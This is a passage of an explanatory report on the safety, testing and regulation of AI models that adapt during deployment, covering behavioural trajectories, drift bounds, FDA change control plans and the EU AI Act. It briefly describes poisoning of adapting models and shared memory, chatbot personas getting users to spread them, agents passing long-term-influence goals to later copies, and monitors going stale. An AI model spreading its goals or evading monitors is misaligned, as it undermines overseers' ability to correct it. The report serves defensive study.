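If all customers shared one model with the same 0.1% chance of a fault, a fault would be much less likely, but it would affect everyone. The expected number of affected customers is one in both cases. Separate copies avoid a single large failure, but the company has to find the faulty copy, and testing a few copies will probably miss it.

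Separate copies also limit the damage from malicious inputs, since an attack on one customer's model doesn't automatically reach the rest. But *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes an attack on models that adapt separately for each client, so separate copies are not immune.

Shared memory has the opposite effect. When one copy saves a lesson, all the others can use it immediately, so a mistaken or malicious lesson spreads as easily as a useful one. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives an early example, in which several instances of the coding agent Claude Code work from the same file of instructions. In the shop example, one bad note about refunds in the shared memory would change the policy at every branch.

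The essay also considers whether values could spread between copies. There is already some evidence that they spread indirectly through people, as certain chatbot personas have encouraged users to post prompts that let others bring up the same persona. Direct spread through a shared memory is still a forecast. The essay argues that an agent whose goal is long-term influence has a reason to pass that goal on to later copies, while most other goals give no such reason. Harmful goals of this kind could therefore spread more readily than harmless ones.

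Storing memories as text makes them easier to inspect, but also easier to copy. An agent whose acquired habits are all in a few files could pass them to a new agent by starting it with the same files, and wouldn't need access to the model's weights.

### Repairing faults and keeping safeguards current

A fixed model can become unsafe because the world around it changes. *AI as an intervention* argues that hospitals cannot rely on static models to keep improving patients' outcomes. It also points out that software can provide evidence about outcomes faster than a drug can, which allows developers to improve a model for groups it serves badly.

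Adaptation improved accuracy in several experiments. In the intensive-care simulation, yearly updates worked better than a fixed model as long as the labels were clean. In the tissue-slide tests by Nielen and colleagues, adaptation corrected a mild bias but made a severe one worse. In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, a language model partly repaired a damaged copy of itself. These results are about accuracy, so they don't show that adaptation can restore refusals.

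Antonelli and colleagues mention initial attempts to use test-time methods to improve a model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). The essay on continual learning suggests giving an agent a little training in its intended character each day before it returns to work. If the agent stores what it learns as text, a filter could also check that text. Both proposals are reasonable, but they require developers to know which behaviour to restore and to notice when it has changed.

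Learning from data is also a slow way to respond to some safety problems. After a warning about a drug, an engineer can immediately edit a system that follows written rules. As *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* points out, a model that learns from medical records has no examples of the new practice yet, and its data favour the old one. Until enough new records exist, a hospital would need a written rule that overrides the model's recommendation.

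## How can a system that keeps changing be tested and approved?

A test result describes the version of the model that the testers used. If the weights stay fixed after release, users get the same version, and the result stays useful until the developer replaces the model or the data change. If the model adapts, users soon have a different version, and the tested one exists only as a saved copy.

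The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of CodeBot, an invented coding assistant whose weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware and knows little about exploiting software flaws. Over the next six months, security researchers discuss such flaws with it, and users who object to its refusals often have legitimate reasons. CodeBot therefore learns more about exploits and refuses less often. The original test report no longer describes its knowledge or refusals, even though nobody has attacked it.

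A system can change substantially through updates that are each too small to notice. Suppose CodeBot complies with 1% of harmful requests at release, and every weekly update multiplies that rate by 1.05. After one week the rate is 1.05%, which no test of practical size could distinguish from 1%. After a year it is 12.6%. Testers would miss the change if they compared each version only with the previous week's, but they would find it by comparing the current version with the release version.

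If the live model learns from the test questions, repeated testing may train it to pass the tests without making it safer. Testers can avoid this by testing a frozen copy and then discarding it. But if developers install only the updates that pass, they may still gradually select for updates that do well on those particular tests.

Software that monitors a model can also go out of date. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers calibrate their monitors on the released version. After the model changes, a monitor may raise false alarms about inputs the model has since learned to handle, or miss kinds of failure that did not exist at release.

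### Testing where a system can go

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing a system's behavioural trajectory, the path of its abilities and tendencies as it changes through use. Their proposal covers systems that learn through their context, an external store or their weights. Everything that carries over from one interaction to the next belongs to an internal state z, and the system draws its output for an input x from the distribution

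p(· | z, x)

A fixed model that handles each question separately always has the same z. In an adapting system, z changes after every interaction, depending on the input, the output and any feedback. The shop agent's note about refunds is part of z, and so are the scales and shifts that Tent adjusts.

Since z can contain billions of numbers, testers measure a much shorter behavioural profile. This profile lists capabilities, such as how far ahead the system can plan, and propensities, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. But a memorised password or new permission to send payments can make a system more dangerous without changing its profile.

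The proposal has two aims. One is to map which profiles a system can reach and how likely each is, so that a developer knows before release how often ordinary use will make refusals unreliable. The other is to forecast where a particular copy is heading, so that someone can intervene before it gets there. Pacchiardi and colleagues would do the mapping in a sandbox, a controlled environment that works roughly like this:

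1. Testers start many copies of the released system.
2. Each copy works through a long series of sessions. Testers write some of the inputs, including attacks. Simulated users, who react to the system's answers, supply others, and an agent may choose some for itself.
3. The copy receives feedback and learns from it as it would in use.
4. At regular intervals, the testers suspend learning and measure the copy's profile.

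The records then serve as training data for a predictive monitor. Each record contains a state, the interactions that followed and the profile the testers later measured, so the training is ordinary supervised learning.

Testing in the sandbox would take a lot of computation. If 300 independent runs produce no dangerous copy, the testers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of copies become dangerous. If a company has 100,000 customers, each with their own copy, nearly 1,000 copies could still become dangerous. With ten checkpoints per run and 1,000 questions at each, the 300 runs require three million answers. The 1% estimate also assumes that simulated users behave like real ones.

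Pacchiardi and colleagues do not report building such a sandbox. They cite, as an example of a predictive monitor, a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its context. This is much easier than predicting how behaviour changes over months of changes to the weights.

### What a sandbox can miss

Long-range forecasts fail if small differences grow. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, the gap between two almost identical states grows exponentially on average. If the growth rate is λ, a gap of δ reaches a limit L after about

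t = ln(L/δ)/λ

steps. Suppose the gap between two copies starts at 0.001, grows by 10% per session, and makes forecasts useless when it reaches 0.1. This takes 48 sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times as accurately adds only 24 more.

Nobody has established whether adapting models behave this way, although Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it plausible for all three kinds of learning. Some runs by Shamsi and colleagues differed only in the random seed, and the gaps between their results show that chance can matter a great deal, but not that differences grow exponentially.

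A system may also have several attractors, which are states it tends to move into from nearby states and then rarely leaves. In tissue-slide tests by Nielen and colleagues, entropy minimisation corrected a mild bias but made a severe one worse, which suggests that it has at least two attractors. A sandbox that simulated only the hospital with the mild bias would have made the method look safe.

Test runs can reveal a bad outcome, but they can't prove that none is possible. Hostile users make the problem worse because they can search for inputs that ordinary users would never send.

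Developers may be able to design systems that are easier to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest contractive updates, which bring any two states closer together. If U(z) is the state after an update on a given input, then for some c below 1,

‖U(z) − U(z′)‖ ≤ c‖z − z′‖

With a contraction factor of c = 0.9, any difference between two copies shrinks to less than 1% of its original size after 44 updates on the same inputs. This is part of why a strongly contractive system is predictable, but it also means that anything useful only one copy had learned fades just as quickly.

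Choosing an agent's built-in goals involves a similar trade-off. An agent that seeks novelty would visit more of its possible states in the sandbox but be harder to forecast, while one that avoids surprise would be steadier but might settle into a bad state. Two simpler suggestions are to stop a system from accumulating experience past the point where forecasts are reliable, and to pause or undo learning when a monitor detects trouble.

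Pacchiardi and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that no general-purpose learning system may be able to avoid chaos and multiple attractors, which they say only experiments can settle. Another is that output filters are enough, but a filter may miss a new ability or catch it too late. A third is that the proposal is not new, since developers already fine-tune models before release to find out what they could become. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that those tests leave out information about how a particular system will be used. The last objection is that users can already build agents that no developer tested, which the researchers see as a further reason to study trajectories.

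A more direct solution, used in traditional online learning, is to run a full set of tests after every update. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible for a general-purpose system that learns separately from each user. They are probably right about that case, but their call for more experiments does little to help a regulator who has to decide now. Their recommendations are also voluntary, and they leave how to enforce them to later work.

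### Drift bounds, logs and separate parts

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests four requirements for models that learn in use. It describes none of them as fully developed, though researchers have tried parts of some.

A drift bound limits how far a model may move from the version that passed its tests, and requires a new test if it moves further. Many adaptation methods already do something similar, such as EATA, which penalises moving away from the source weights. But distance in the weights is a poor guide to behaviour, as the tests by Hoang and colleagues showed.

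An operator can instead run the tested version and the current version of a classifier on the same inputs and count how often they disagree. Wherever they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so

|accuracy of current version − accuracy of tested version| ≤ share of inputs on which they disagree

Measuring how often the current version disagrees with an earlier one needs no labels. If they disagree on 3% of inputs, their accuracy on the full set of inputs differs by at most 3 percentage points. A strict limit on disagreement therefore also rules out large improvements. Raising a ResNet-50 from 18% to 49% accuracy on ImageNet-C, for example, requires disagreement on at least 31% of the images. An overall limit can also miss a change concentrated in one type of input. If harmful requests make up 1% of inputs, a model could start complying with all of them and stay within a 3% limit, so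 refusals need a separate limit.

Update logs record what a model learned from its users, so that investigators can trace a change in behaviour. In the weight-editing experiments by Fan and colleagues, the log mainly helped the model continue its work. To replay the updates, an auditor would need the inputs in order, any feedback, the random seeds and regular copies of the weights. Such a log may hold a lot of private information. It can show which update caused a fault, but the fault may still be hard to remove from the weights.

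Another requirement would be to separate a model's stable parts, which hold the safety training, from the parts that learn. Language models with adapters already have this structure, as does the long-context model by Tandon and colleagues. The separation makes an update easy to remove, but it doesn't make the update safe. An adapter adds its output to that of the frozen original weights, so it can weaken a refusal without changing them.

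Continuous certification would replace one-off approval with ongoing monitoring, in which regulators see a model's behaviour in real time. Researchers have tested alarms that could supply some of this information, but alarms that work without labels rely on assumptions that can be checked only with labels.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also hopes that interpretability research, which studies how networks work internally, will help. If researchers knew which internal features produce refusals, software could check after every update whether those features were intact. This might take fewer resources than testing behaviour and give earlier warning, but mature methods for tracking features as a model learns don't yet exist.

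### Approving changes in advance

For a narrow product, such as software that reads one kind of scan, testing every update is realistic. Normally, a manufacturer in the United States needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let FDA authorise planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains the three parts such a plan should contain for AI software, and the August 2025 version keeps the same three parts.

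The table applies these parts to one of FDA's hypothetical examples, software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The impact assessment entry is an illustration added for this report.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, how often it will happen, and whether it is automatic or manual, and global or local | Retrain on more data to reduce false alarms |
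| Modification protocol | Rules for data, retraining, testing and installing updates, with pass marks set in advance | False alarms must fall significantly, and sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together | Weigh fewer false alarms against the risk of missing an emergency |

The protocol should keep test data away from the model's developers and require the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one. If an update fails and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to an unrelated cause, it records the failure and doesn't install the update. The plan should also explain how users will learn about changes and how the manufacturer will monitor the device afterwards.

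A plan is optional and the guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer with an authorised plan has to follow it. Departing from the plan would generally make it illegal to sell the device. In the intensive-care example, the manufacturer may install a retrained model that raises fewer false alarms and passes the agreed tests. If the model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs new permission to advertise that ability. In another of FDA's examples, a company follows its plan to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to change the standard that defines a correct answer. The planned tests no longer apply, so this also requires a new submission.

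The guidance explicitly covers software that updates itself automatically, which it also calls continuous learning. It allows for devices that adapt continuously and for devices that adapt differently at different hospitals. FDA says it will consider plans for such updates, taking their extra complexity into account, and suggests that manufacturers limit what automatic updates can do. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, officials recommended discussing automatic or local updates with the agency before submitting an application.

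These conditions are hard for test-time adaptation to meet. Planned changes have to be specific, and the manufacturer has to be able to verify them. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that a plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning". Tent updates after every batch, without labels, so it cannot pass a labelled test before each update. A manufacturer would presumably have to show in advance that every update within the boundaries is acceptable.

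The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning as of June 2026, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring such devices, but manufacturers generally lock the models once they are on the market. An update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, shows how a plan works. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers put each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version was not unacceptably worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients. This is periodic retraining, in which the model stays fixed between versions.

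A plan also can't cover changes that nobody foresaw, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice slow deterioration. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because that is not a reportable event.

### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider puts a high-risk AI system on the market, to check that the system meets the law's requirements. High-risk systems include those used for hiring and credit scoring, and many medical devices. If the provider later makes a substantial modification, the system needs a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

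Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the time of the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant, so merely stating that the model will learn from its users is unlikely to be enough.

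This resembles the FDA's system, but the Act doesn't always involve an outside reviewer. For hiring and credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself, so no regulator has to approve the planned changes before release.

Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations. They must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain. In the intensive-care simulation by Adam and colleagues, for example, the most effective measure was to omit from later training the patients whom the model had flagged.

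Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these rules were to start on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers planning a release can check the current consolidated text of the Act for the dates that apply.

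Medical devices in the EU must also comply with a separate regulation. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that an update can count as a significant change and require a new assessment, and that the cost often leads manufacturers to sell a fixed model. The reform would introduce change control plans like those in the United States. These plans would help only with changes that a manufacturer can predict when applying, and such changes are often difficult to predict for the systems that adapt most.

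### Small losses that add up

A model can become much worse through a series of updates that each pass a reasonable test. An approval test usually allows a small loss of accuracy, because no test can prove that two models are exactly equal, and these losses can add up.

Suppose a company tests an update every month on 1,600 fresh cases and allows the new version to be up to 2 percentage points less accurate than the current one. If exactly one of the two versions is right on 4% of the cases, the measured difference has a standard error of 0.5 points. The company approves the update if it can be 95% confident that the true loss is below 2 points, which requires a measured loss of less than about 1.2 points. An update with a true loss of 1 point will pass about 64% of the time. If every update has that true loss, the company will install about eight in a year and lose about 8 points of accuracy.

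In *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) simulated a long series of proposed updates and compared rules for approving them. Accuracy regularly deteriorated under simple rules that did not control errors across the whole series. They called this decline bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where each new drug can be slightly worse than the last and still pass.

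FDA recommends comparing each update with the original as well as the latest version, which prevents much of the loss. In the example, once the model has lost 1 point, an update that loses another point would be 2 points worse than the original and would pass only 5% of the time. But if the company tries eleven such updates, the chance that at least one passes is 43%.

The company therefore has to limit errors over the whole series. It could divide its 5% allowance for mistakes among the 12 tests, giving each about 0.42%. The chance of approving even one update during the year that is at least 2 points worse than the original would then stay below 5%. An update exactly as good as the original would still pass 91% of the time, compared with 99% when each test used the full 5%.

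Feng and colleagues designed more efficient rules on the same principle. One limits the expected number of bad approvals, and the other limits bad approvals as a share of the total. In their simulations, both rules controlled bio-creep without substantially reducing the approval of beneficial updates.

The guarantees hold only while the population and data source stay constant, but companies usually want updates because the data have changed. If a new scanner reduced the original model's accuracy from 90% to 60%, an update that was no worse than the original could still be useless. The company therefore needs to test each update against a fixed minimum standard on recent data, as well as against earlier versions. It also needs new test cases over time, because developers who keep choosing updates by their results on the same cases will gradually fit the model to those cases.

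### Releasing and undoing updates

An operator can let a copy of the model adapt while the live model stays fixed. This shadow copy receives the same inputs, but nobody acts on its predictions. After a while, engineers freeze the copy, test it on recent labelled cases and for safety, and install it only if it passes, so users always get a model that has been tested.

Running a shadow copy requires the computation of a second model and delays the benefit of adapting. A delay of a day is acceptable when customers' habits change slowly, but not when a car drives into fog. For fast changes, the operator has to test the adaptation procedure itself on many possible streams, limit what it can change, and reset it often. A shadow copy, like a silent trial in a hospital, also cannot reveal feedback loops.

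Releasing an update to a few users first limits the harm if the tests missed something. This is most valuable when the correct answers (labels) arrive late. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day with an error rate of 2%, and an update raises this to 3%. A test with an 80% chance of detecting the increase and a 5% chance of a false alarm needs about 1,400 labelled cases. If labels arrive immediately, a full release supplies enough in under four hours, after about 14 extra errors. If labels arrive 14 days late, a full release causes about 1,400 extra errors before the operator can detect the problem. Releasing the update to 1% of cases takes 28 days to supply enough labels but causes only about 28 extra errors.

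The operator should also keep running a frozen reference model, usually the source model, on a sample of inputs. The adapting model's accuracy can be lower than the reference model's by no more than the rate at which the two disagree. If some cases are labelled, the comparison also helps to identify the cause of a problem. The data have probably changed if both models have become less accurate, but the updates are probably the cause if only the adapting model has.

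Rollback means returning to an earlier version that passed its tests. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria and a plan for doing this. Engineers need to save everything that affects the model's behaviour, including its normalisation statistics, adapters, written memory and software settings. If a shop's agent follows the wrong refund policy because of a note in its memory, restoring its weights won't fix the problem while the note is still there. A rollback also doesn't undo decisions that people have already made on the model's advice, or correct training records that the faulty version influenced. The newest saved version that passes tests on recent data is often a better choice than the original, which may no longer suit current conditions.

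The operator should decide before release what will trigger a new test. FDA's guidance mentions a set date, a certain amount of new data and a detected shift in the data as possible triggers for retraining, and these are also sensible reasons to test. An adapting system needs further triggers, such as a set number of updates, too much disagreement with the reference model, or an alarm from a monitor. A new group of users or a new tool should also trigger a test, even if the weights haven't changed. For example, a shop's agent that gains the ability to send payments can lose the shop money through mistakes that used to produce wrong answers.
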